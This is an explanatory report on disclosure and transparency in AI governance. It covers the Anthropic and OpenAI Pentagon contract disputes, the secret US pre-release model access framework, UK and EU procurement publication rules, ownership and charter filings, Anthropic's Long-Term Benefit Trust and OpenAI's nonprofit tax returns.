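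Each side's argument has a weak point. Amodei acknowledged that some of the surveillance Anthropic opposed might be legal, so a promise to obey the law would not rule it out. And if the department had no intention of using Claude for mass surveillance, it is hard to see what it would have lost, beyond the principle, by agreeing to the limit. Neither side published the draft contract language, which might have shown how far apart they were. Anthropic said the latest version made "virtually no progress" on the two limits, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

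On 27 February President Trump ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a supply chain risk. The same day OpenAI reached an agreement to deploy its models on classified systems, and its CEO, Sam Altman, announced it on X.

OpenAI published some of the contract's wording one day later, faster than a listed company has to report a material agreement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit systems. OpenAI said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems, and involve staff with security clearances. It claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work,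 including Anthropic's. Outsiders could not check this claim because neither full contract was public.

The published clauses are weaker than the red lines. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused to accept. The clause on autonomous weapons applies only where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy already requires human control, so it adds no new prohibition. The contract cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but doesn't ban such weapons.

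OpenAI argued that a later change in the law would not loosen the contract, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published text supports this only in part, since it gives a date for the weapons directive (25 January 2023) but not for the other laws and policies it mentions. OpenAI may well be right about the full contract. It also has a practical argument that doesn't depend on the wording, which is that a cloud-only model is hard to build into a drone that has to work without a connection.

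After criticism, OpenAI published two more clauses on 2 March. One prohibits the department from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home. The other extends this to tracking people with commercially bought data, which Amodei had worried about. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official said the word "intentionally" would let the department excuse almost anything as an accident.

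OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service. Neither new clause mentions this. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept he did not believe the contract contained such a provision. Neither source is neutral, since Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but anyone can check that the provision is missing from the published text. OpenAI wrote on its page that serving those agencies would need "a new agreement", while Altman wrote of a "follow-on modification" to the existing one, which could be much easier to miss.

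Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, first promised a fuller explanation of the terms, then told a critic on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." She was legally correct, because OpenAI was a private company and no procurement rule required either side to publish the contract.

| Date in 2026 | Who chose to disclose | What became public | Missing at that point |
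|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Anthropic | The two uses its contracts had never included | Contract text; the department's draft |
| 26 February | Defense Department | Its demand for "all lawful purposes" | Contract text; its draft |
| 27 February | OpenAI | That an agreement existed, and its principles | All the wording |
| 28 February | OpenAI | Clauses on weapons, intelligence and policing | Price, length, the rest of the contract |
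| 2 March | OpenAI | Two clauses on domestic surveillance | Any clause excluding the NSA |
| 5 March | Anthropic | Legal basis and scope of the designation | The letter itself |

The row for 5 March refers to the department's letter confirming the designation. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had received the letter the day before. By his account, the designation restricted customers only when they used Claude directly in work for the department, and the statute behind it required the least restrictive means of protecting the supply chain.

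Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two separate legal designations (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

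The appeals court's reasoning matters for safety as well as for contracts. The majority accepted that a customer can treat a developer's power to change its models as a security risk, and developers often make such changes, sometimes so that the models refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic listed the designation as a business risk in its prospectus.

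### The pre-release access framework

Some agreements between the government and AI companies involve no purchase, so they do not appear in the contract records. The most important is a framework under which developers can give the government early access to their strongest models.

On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to frontier AI models. The full order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is public. It sets up a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which they select together with the government. The order rules out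 a mandatory licence. It protects developers' secrets with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and it doesn't require officials to publish the framework or the partners' names.

Events that month made the arrangement look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide, with 90 minutes' notice. Mythos 5 returned first to trusted partners that the government did not name, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. Neither company was publicly listed at the time. Form 8-K has no item for a government order to withdraw a product, so a listed developer would have had some discretion over whether to report one, though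 Nasdaq's rules would probably have required it to disclose the order promptly.

Officials finished the framework by their August deadline and showed it to a group of AI companies, but not to the public. On 3 August an unnamed White House official said the framework was unclassified, but that this didn't mean the administration was "going to broadcast them to everyone". Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered only closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release, and had no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered.

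Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations on the left and right had signed a letter asking the government to publish the framework. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, also filed a request for it and told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that final agency decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". Critics accepted that the government might need to classify the test itself, since developers could use a published threshold to stay just under it, but they objected to hiding the procedure.

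Protect Democracy filed its FOIA request on 7 August and sued on 1 September. By mid-September the government had produced 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories, including the framework's text, the trusted partners and the legal authority for the programme.

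On 30 October, 84 days after the request, the government refused to release any of the records it had found in those categories. The records came to 30 documents totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which analysed the government's index. The framework itself is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The other records are a draft executive order and 28 messages, mostly emails, telling AI labs which partners could have early access to a model. In its report on the refusal, The Information noted that the two sides had reached an agreement in September about the records.

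The government's reasons vary in strength. It withheld the partners' names partly under Exemption 4, because it had taken them from the developers' confidential customer lists. Customer lists are a standard example of a trade secret, but withholding the names also prevents anyone from checking whether officials favoured particular companies. The government cited Exemption 1 for the framework and said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Exemption 1 covers only classified information, and in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. The government can sometimes classify a document after someone has requested it, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but the index gives no reason for the change.

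The seven pages also very likely contain something the government could release. The executive order had already made public the 30-day limit and the role of trusted partners, and a redacted copy would at least show whether the framework adds any obligations. Bot Mutiny's analysis, published on 6 November, found no court ruling on the exemptions.

This may be the most serious gap in the US system for safety oversight. Unlike most defence contracts, the framework could affect when a dangerous model is released and who gets it first. Yet the developers that have seen it know more about the government's AI policy than most of Congress does. Legislators can't tell whether developers may withdraw from the framework, whether the government tests for anything besides cyber capabilities, or what happens if a model does badly in testing.

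### Contract publication in the UK and the EU

The UK goes further than the US by requiring public bodies to publish the text of large contracts. Under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, a public body must generally publish a notice with the main details of a contract within 30 days of signing it. If the contract is worth more than £5 million, the body must also publish a copy within 90 days of signing. It can black out commercially sensitive terms if there is an overriding public interest in doing so, and it can withhold information to protect national security.

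If the four Pentagon awards had been ordinary British contracts signed on 14 July 2025, the government would have had to publish the notices by 12 August and the contracts by 11 October. Unless it had redacted the permitted uses, the public could have read them more than four months before Amodei described Anthropic's. This comparison overstates UK disclosure, because the Act exempts many defence and national security contracts, and the government could have used an exemption for these.

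EU rules are closer to the American ones. For contracts above certain values, a public body must publish an award notice within 30 days, or 48 for defence contracts, with the winner's name and the price. It can leave out details that would harm the public interest or a company's legitimate commercial interests, and member states can exempt contracts that touch on essential security interests. The rules generally don't require the public body to publish the contract itself. Some member states go further. In Slovakia, most public contracts don't take effect until the day after the public body publishes them online.

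The British government has also published agreements that procurement rules don't cover. It released its memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July, on the days it announced them. Both are short, broad and not legally binding, so readers learn much less from them than they probably would from the American framework. But they show that a government can publish the text of an agreement with a frontier developer on the day it announces it.

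## Changes of ownership and control

A new owner can drop an AI developer's safety commitments. In the US, a listed company has to report a change of control within four business days, and its largest shareholders have to report their own stakes. A private company has to report some changes to government offices, which keep the reports confidential, but doesn't have to report others at all.

Outside researchers bought Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware and published it while the company was private. But the agreement governing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of Anthropic's directors, stayed secret until October 2026.

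### What listed companies and their owners report

Item 5.01 of Form 8-K applies once a company's board or an authorised officer knows that control of the company has changed. SEC rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, a contract or other means. The report must name who gained control and who gave it up, and describe the deal, the price, the source of the money and any understanding between the two sides about board seats.

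Item 5.02 covers directors and top executives who join or leave. Item 5.03 covers charter amendments that the company has not already described in a proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before a vote. Both items have the same four-day deadline.

The definition of control is broad but hard to apply to a company like Anthropic, where a trust elects most of the directors and the founders hold a majority of the other votes. If the founders lost that majority, Anthropic could argue that control had not changed because the trust still elected most of the directors.

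Anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent of a class of a listed company's voting shares must file a Schedule 13D within five business days after the day of the acquisition. The filing must disclose the buyer's identity, the source of the money, any agreements about the shares, and any plans to merge the company or change its board. The buyer must report material changes within two business days.

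Investors who aren't seeking control can often file a shorter form, Schedule 13G. People who held their shares before the company listed usually qualify, and they have until 45 days after the end of the quarter in which it listed. For Anthropic's early backers, the deadline is 16 February 2027, allowing for a weekend and a federal holiday. That is almost three months after its shares began trading.

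A shareholder could own tens of billions of dollars of Anthropic's stock without reaching a 5 per cent disclosure threshold. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story, gave Anthropic's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion, and 5 per cent of that is $75 billion. Fund managers with more than $100 million in listed shares must publish their holdings, but only once a quarter.

Schedule 13D also does not cover non-voting shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. Either company could therefore probably own well over 5 per cent of Anthropic without having to file.

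Section 16 of the Securities Exchange Act requires directors, senior officers and owners of more than 10 per cent of a registered class of shares to report their holdings when they take on the role, or when the company lists, and then to report most trades within two business days. Since 2023 this deadline has also applied to gifts. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. When a founder who is a director or senior officer gives away shares, the public should learn of it within two business days.

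### What private companies tell the government

Private companies still have to go through merger control. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the parties to a purchase of voting shares worth more than about $134 million generally have to notify the antitrust agencies and wait 30 days before completing it. The agencies can't publish the filing or release it under the Freedom of Information Act, but they can give it to Congress. Outsiders usually learn of a filing only if the agencies end the waiting period early, because they then publish the parties' names.

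The Act doesn't cover purchases of non-voting shares, so Amazon and Google could invest billions of dollars in Anthropic without notifying anyone of them. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission ordered both companies, along with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to provide information about their partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. The UK's competition authority also reviewed the two Anthropic investments and decided in 2024 that neither qualified for a merger investigation. The public learned more about these partnerships from the American report and the British decisions than from any merger filing.

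A deal between two companies that the same person already controls is also exempt. If Elon Musk held at least half the votes in both xAI and SpaceX, their merger in February 2026 needed no notification.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, may review foreign investments for national security risks. Most filings are voluntary, but some must be made at least 30 days before the deal closes, for example when a foreign government has a large interest in an investor that is buying a large stake in a company with sensitive technology. A full review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45.

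The law requires the committee to keep filings confidential, though it can brief Congress in private. OpenAI's autumn share sale attracted investors from the United Arab Emirates, and outsiders cannot find out whether the committee reviewed their stakes. If it did, it may have set conditions, such as denying an investor access to technical information. Those conditions could matter more for safety than the size of the stake.

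### Registers of owners

Congress created a federal register of company owners in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. Companies had to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, who owned at least 25 per cent of them or had substantial control. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the US, so the requirement now applies only to foreign companies registered to do business there.

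The exemption probably made little difference to developers. The Act already excused companies with more than 20 full-time employees in the US, a US office and over $5 million in US sales, and the register was never open to the public. The exemption mattered more for small shell companies, which could hold a developer's shares on behalf of someone else. New York's AI law, by contrast, requires ownership statements from large developers.

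A private company usually knows much more than the government about who owns it. Anthropic (2026) warned in February that any sale of its shares without the board's approval was void, and that it would not recognise the buyer as a shareholder. The company could therefore keep an accurate list of its owners without publishing any of it.

In the UK, private companies must tell Companies House who controls them, and anyone can search the register for free. It covers people who hold more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, who can appoint or remove a majority of the board, or who otherwise have significant influence or control. Companies have 14 days to report a change.

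If Anthropic had been a British private company in 2026, it would probably have had to name each trustee, because together they could appoint most of its board. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined the trust in June, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment on 9 July, 9 to 38 days later. A British company that disclosed the appointment on 9 July would have met the 14-day deadline only if Bernanke had joined in the last few days of June.

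The British register would have shown Bernanke's name and the kind of control the trustees held, but not the trust agreement or the votes needed to change it.

### Charters become public when filed

An American company's charter sets out its classes of shares, who elects the directors and, for a public benefit corporation, its stated purpose. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, a charter amendment takes effect only once the company files it with the state, which puts the change on the public record.

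Changes to a company's charter can go unnoticed even when the record is public. Delaware sells copies of charters but doesn't post them online or announce amendments, so outsiders have to order a copy to check for changes. A copy of Anthropic's March 2025 charter cost one buyer $60. xAI, which was incorporated in Nevada, had dropped its status as a benefit corporation by May 2024. The press didn't report this until August 2025, though the record had been available for more than a year.

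Old charters also show how a company's purpose has changed. Willison (2026) compared copies that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. In 2021 Anthropic's purpose was to develop AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead.

### Anthropic's charter and the missing agreement

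In 2023 Anthropic created Class T shares and gave them all to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. The shares at first let the trust elect one of the company's five directors. As time passed and the company raised money, that number rose to two and then, in November 2024, to a majority of three. Anthropic has since expanded the board to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them.

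The rights attached to the Class T shares were set out in the charter, and anyone could buy a copy of it. Nobody had to file the trust agreement, which contained the rules for the trustees. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had helped draft the agreement as the company's outside lawyers, described it in general terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees served one-year terms and chose their successors after consulting the company. A supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but the article gave no percentages.

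Stein-Perlman (2024) argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the missing percentages could determine whether the trust had any real power. If shareholders could easily abolish the trust, the trustees might avoid doing anything shareholders disliked, even if nobody ever called a vote.

In June 2024 Stein-Perlman ordered the charter from Delaware and found some of the percentages. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes two ways for shareholders to approve a change to the trust's rights under the charter. Until November 2025, the first required 75 per cent of all general votes, and the second required majorities of three groups: the founders' voting shares, the Series A shares held by early investors, and the other voting preferred shares. After that date, the first required 85 per cent, and the second required 75 per cent of the founders' shares, half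 of the Series A and 75 per cent of the other preferred.

The change also needed the votes of 75 per cent of the directors, or four on a five-member board. Once the trust had elected three directors, at least two of them would therefore have had to agree. This protected the trust's right to elect directors, but a change to the trust agreement could still have weakened that right.

The charter also referred to agreements that outsiders could not read. loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that earlier versions required certain decisions, listed in a private agreement, to be approved by either the director elected by preferred shareholders or 61 per cent of the board. The trust's majority of three directors out of five (60 per cent) therefore could not make those decisions alone, and outsiders couldn't tell which decisions they were. The September 2026 charter no longer contained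 the rule.

On 7 October 2026, 19 days before Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly, the trust agreement and a voting agreement mentioned in the charter were still private. It was even hard to tell who had appointed which director. Anthropic's announcement that Chris Liddell was joining the board didn't mention the trust, so loops had to work out by elimination who had appointed him.

### Advance notice to the trustees

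Anthropic's charter requires the company to notify the trust before taking certain steps. Morley and colleagues called this "advance notice of certain key actions by the board". Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the steps as ones that "could significantly alter the corporation or its business". Neither account listed the steps.

From July 2024, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* required the company to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring shares carrying at least half of the total votes. loops reported that the company also had to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model.

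The notice about models is the more unusual of the two because Form 8-K has no item for transferring a model. A listed company would have to report a transfer only if the deal fell under another item. The notice's scope also depends on what counts as a transfer, and a narrow definition might leave out the copies of Claude that run on SpaceX's machines.

Five calendar days' notice can leave the trustees little time to act. If Anthropic gave notice on a Thursday for a transfer the following Tuesday, they would have two full working days. They could replace the trust's directors with others who might vote against the deal, but this would help only if the board still had a vote to take. Under the charter as researchers described it, the trust received notice of important decisions and could block them only through its directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*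 (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said more broadly that the trust could block such decisions.

If a private developer sold a majority of its voting shares, the antitrust agencies would therefore usually know at least 30 days before closing and the trustees at least five days before, but the public would have no right to know. The trustees can act on a warning more directly than the public could, but they are chosen by other trustees and, at first, by the company. If they missed the significance of a sale, nobody outside would be able to point it out.

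Trustees can also ask for information. Morley and colleagues described a broad right to request whatever was reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but the company could withhold confidential customer information. Government agencies that buy Claude are customers, so if Anthropic used this exception for a defence contract, the trustees might know no more than the public about what the agency could do with the model.

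### Who can overrule the trust after the listing

Anthropic published the trust agreement as Exhibit 99.1 to its Form S-1 on 26 October 2026, along with an agreement among the founders. The prospectus also described a new Class F share, which belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own. According to Anthropic, this single share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters but no vote on the directors whom the trust elects.

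Public shareholders can't elect or remove any director without the founders' support. The trust chooses most of the directors, and the founders' votes normally decide the rest. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes from the filing that the founders can't use Class F to remove the trust's directors, and that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management.

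The founder share also affects who could change the trust. Outside investors have only 49.9 per cent of the votes, so they can't win any supermajority vote that counts Class F without the founders. The founders can't win alone either. If the threshold were 85 per cent, as in the charter before the listing, they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70 per cent of the other votes. The listing has therefore made it much harder for investors to overrule the trust, though founders and investors who agree might still be able to.

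According to Rijo, the exhibits include two irrevocable proxies that already let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cast some of those other votes, which belong to shares held by two charities. A founder can therefore give shares to a charity and leave the votes with the chief executive, at least if the charity has signed such a proxy.

Trustees can also weaken the trust by leaving a board seat empty. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down on 22 May. The trust still had the right to appoint a majority, but by 7 October it had not filled the seat, which left the board with three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The CEO could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

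The founders' control can lapse. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. KSL reported that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust's share has no expiry date. The filing covers the possibility that someone with no commitment to the mission obtains that share, in which case directors would still have to follow the rules on the public benefit purpose.

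Anthropic now has to report a director's departure within four business days. When the trust appoints a director, the report should also name the trust, because Item 5.02 requires companies to disclose who arranged the selection. But Form 8-K has no item for a change in the trustees, who pick most of the directors, so Anthropic can still choose when to announce one.

It is less clear whether Anthropic must disclose amendments to the trust agreement. It filed the agreement under exhibit number 99, which the SEC uses for additional documents that companies choose to file, rather than as a material contract, so it could argue that later amendments need no filing. A material amendment might still fall under Item 1.01 if the company is a party to the agreement, and Item 5.03 would cover a change to the trust's rights in the charter.

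### Should Anthropic have published sooner?

Anthropic created the trust to address harm to outsiders. Customers and suppliers can bargain with the company, but the general public can't, and Anthropic argued that AI could affect the public on an unprecedented scale. Corporate law ordinarily makes directors answer to shareholders. The trust was meant to make most of Anthropic's directors also answer to people with no financial stake, mainly for rare, extreme decisions such as how carefully to test a dangerous model.

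The company also called the trust an experiment. It let large supermajorities of shareholders change the trust because a new design might go wrong, and it raised the thresholds over time because it expected the stakes to grow. These are sensible reasons to let shareholders override the trust, but they don't explain why the percentages had to be secret.

Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic withheld the agreement because its terms would look weak. He asked the company to publish the rules for changing the trust and to commit to announcing any change. If it wouldn't, he suggested that an independent auditor could read the agreement and publish an opinion. He thought shareholders might need a way to intervene if the trustees misused their power, so he didn't argue that the trust should have as much power as possible.

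Reading the charter changed some of his views. After looking further into who held which shares, he tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable". He had worried about a clause that lets shareholders enforce the trust, but another reader told him it was normal in Delaware. He kept asking for the agreement itself. His experience makes his theory that the company had something embarrassing to hide less likely. It also supports publication, because the text reassured a critic more than the company's summary had.

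Secrecy might have had some commercial value. A hostile investor who knows the thresholds can work out whose shares to buy, and Anthropic may have wanted to revise an untested design without an argument each time. The first reason was weak, because anyone who ordered a copy of the charter could already see percentages.

A securities rule eventually required Anthropic to disclose the trust agreement. Investors could read it before trading began, about three years after Anthropic created the trust. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported the latest appointment five days before the prospectus came out and expected the listing to put more pressure on the governance structure.

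| Event | When it happened | First public | Lag | Would a listed company have to file a Form 8-K? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust agreement | 2023 | 26 October 2026 | About three years | Only if it is a material contract |
| xAI drops benefit corporation status | By May 2024 | August 2025, in the press | At least 15 months | Yes, as a charter change |
| Jason Matheny leaves Anthropic's trust | December 2023 | By 31 May 2024 | Up to six months | No |
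| Ben Bernanke joins Anthropic's trust | June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 9 to 38 days | No |
| Jay Kreps leaves Anthropic's board | May 2026 | 22 May 2026, in a post by Kreps | Apparently none | Yes |

The trustee rows suggest that Anthropic announced changes faster as it grew. The trust's two AI safety specialists were Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation think tank, and Paul Christiano, who left in April 2024. After both had left, outsiders who believed the original five trustees were still serving were relying on expertise the trust no longer had.

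### Google's stake and the benefit report

Outsiders had an even harder time finding out how much of Anthropic its biggest suppliers owned. In 2024 the company said that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, and an unnamed source told *Time* that each owned less than 15 per cent. In March 2025 the press obtained court filings from the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business. The filings showed that Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic, could own no more than 15 per cent, and had no voting rights, no board seats and no right to observe board meetings.

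No disclosure rule had made this public. The stake wasn't material enough to Alphabet for a Form 8-K, Anthropic was private, and Form D doesn't generally name investors. The figures became public because the government was trying to break up part of Google's business, for reasons that had little to do with who owned Anthropic. Amazon's limit became public only in the exhibits to the prospectus, where Rijo found a cap of 12 per cent.

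At least once every two years, a Delaware public benefit corporation must also give its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board uses to measure progress, the relevant facts and an assessment. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have it audited by an outsider unless its charter or bylaws require it.

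Anthropic published a Public Benefit Report in 2026, although Delaware law would have let it send the report only to shareholders. Such a report describes the company's aims to the public, but the company chooses the objectives and measures, and the statute doesn't require it to disclose its contracts or its trustees' advice.

Shareholders who sue directors for neglecting the public benefit can use these statements as evidence. In a private company, they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares, which would cost $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. OpenAI's for-profit company became a public benefit corporation in its October 2025 restructuring, so its first statement may not be due until October 2027.

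## Nonprofit filings and attorneys general

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's for-profit company, so OpenAI has duties under charity law that most start-ups don't. The foundation must publish an annual tax return, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise it. But the return can appear almost two years after the events it covers, and it leaves out the for-profit company's contracts. The attorneys general get three weeks' notice of some changes of control, but nobody has to make that notice public.

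### What a charity reports each year

Most sizeable US charities file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. A company's tax return is confidential, but a charity must, for three years, give a copy of its Form 990 to anyone who asks. The table shows the parts of the form that relate to agreements, with the answers from OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024.

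| What the charity reports | Where | OpenAI nonprofit's answer for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant changes to its governing documents | Part VI, line 4 | Yes, a new name |
| Loans, grants and business dealings with insiders | Part IV, lines 25 to 28; Schedule L | None |
| Organisations it controls or is related to | Part IV, lines 33 and 34; Schedule R | 13 entities, with no amounts |
| Disposal of more than 25 per cent of its net assets | Part IV, line 32; Schedule N | None |

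A charity describes changes to its governing documents in its own words and doesn't have to attach the new text. Line 4 covers changes since the charity filed its previous return, so OpenAI's return for 2024 includes a change from October 2025. OpenAI described only the change of name from OpenAI, Inc. to the OpenAI Foundation.

Insiders include directors, senior officers, founders, major donors, their families and companies they control. The charity must report insiders' dealings with it, but generally not their dealings with its taxable subsidiaries. In 2019 OpenAI signed a non-binding letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from Rain, a start-up in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested. If the for-profit arm had bought the chips, the charity would not have had to report the purchase on Schedule L. The public learned of the letter from *Wired* in December 2023.

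Pay is an exception, because a charity must report what related organisations pay its directors and officers. In 2024 OpenAI's for-profit side paid Altman $65,638 and each of the nonprofit's eight independent directors between $53,494 and $143,702. Directors' fees are normal, but these directors were supervising the company that paid them.

### Why a deal can take 22 months to appear

A charity whose financial year ends in December must file its annual return by 15 May and can get an automatic six-month extension to 15 November. OpenAI has been filing close to the later date. Altman signed the return for 2023, OpenAI (2024), on 13 November 2024. He signed the next one on 17 November 2025, the last permitted day because the 15th was a Saturday.

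If the nonprofit had made a reportable deal on 2 January 2024, the public might therefore have waited more than 22 months to read about it. A listed company that signed a material agreement that day would have had to file a Form 8-K by 8 January. The nonprofit's lag depends mostly on the month of signing, and a deal made on 31 December 2024 would have appeared after about ten and a half months.

The nonprofit restructured its holdings on 28 October 2025, so the transaction belonged in its 2025 return, due by 16 November 2026. The New York Times obtained that return and reported on it on 1 December 2026, 399 days after the deal closed.

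### What OpenAI's returns revealed

OpenAI reported that the nonprofit ended 2024 with $14.7 million in assets, nearly all cash. It had one employee and had given $7.6 million in grants, many to universities for research on controlling very capable AI. In October 2024, investors had valued the company it controlled at $157 billion. The nonprofit's right to run the company and its claim on profits above the limit for other investors added nothing to its balance sheet.

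The 2025 return listed the nonprofit's stake as $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares at the end of 2025, according to the newspaper report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) had already valued the stake at about $130 billion on the day of the restructuring. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, could have chosen not to give a figure.

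The change that attracted the most attention was to the mission statement. Ebrahim (2026), a scholar of nonprofit accountability, noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from it in its 2024 return. In earlier returns, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", and it is now to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most work, "benefits all of humanity".

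The new wording is weaker evidence of a change in policy than it looks. OpenAI had used almost the same wording in its 2018 charter, and the old phrase still appears elsewhere in the 2024 return. The nonprofit's legal mission is in its certificate of incorporation, not its tax return. Still, Ebrahim could make the comparison only because the returns are public and nonprofits answer the same question on them every year.

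A charity's application for tax exemption is also public. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reported in October 2024 that OpenAI's 2016 application listed a $10 million loan from Altman. On its 2024 return, OpenAI wrote "No documents available to the public except as required by law" in the space for explaining how it shares its governing documents and financial statements.

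### Where the subsidiary's contracts go

Form 990 covers the organisation that files it. A taxable subsidiary files its own return, which the IRS keeps confidential. On Schedule R, OpenAI lists 13 related entities with their addresses, places of registration and controlling entities, and describes the activity of each as "Research and Technology". OpenAI left the columns for the nonprofit's share of each company's income and assets blank, explaining that the nonprofit was not allocated any income or loss in 2024.

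The for-profit company lost about $5 billion in 2024, according to leaked accounts that the Financial Times reported and Asianet Newsable (2026) summarised. The nonprofit's deficit that year was $7.1 million.

None of OpenAI's compute deals or Pentagon contracts would appear on the form, because the for-profit side signs them. The 2024 return mentions a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory to study the use of AI in biology labs, but only as one of the year's achievements, without terms or a price. If OpenAI's nonprofit had rented the computing itself, the form would have shown the total it spent and probably named the provider among its five highest-paid contractors.

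Private foundations, charities usually funded by a single donor, follow stricter rules. Federal law bans most of their business dealings with insiders and limits how much of a company they can own. But Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains how OpenAI's nonprofit has kept its public charity status. Public charities mostly have to report such dealings and keep them fair.

### Notice to state attorneys general

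State attorneys general supervise charities partly because a charity has no shareholders who could sue its directors. Under section 5913 of California's Corporations Code, a charity must give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets outside its usual activities. The attorney general can waive the notice, and the section doesn't require the charity to tell anyone else.

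The rule does not fit OpenAI well because it was written for charities formed under California law, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. The "substantially all" test is also hard to apply to an organisation that had $14.7 million in its accounts but controlled one of the most valuable private companies in the world. Giving up that control would dispose of nearly everything the nonprofit had if control counts as an asset, but of nothing if only the balance sheet counts.

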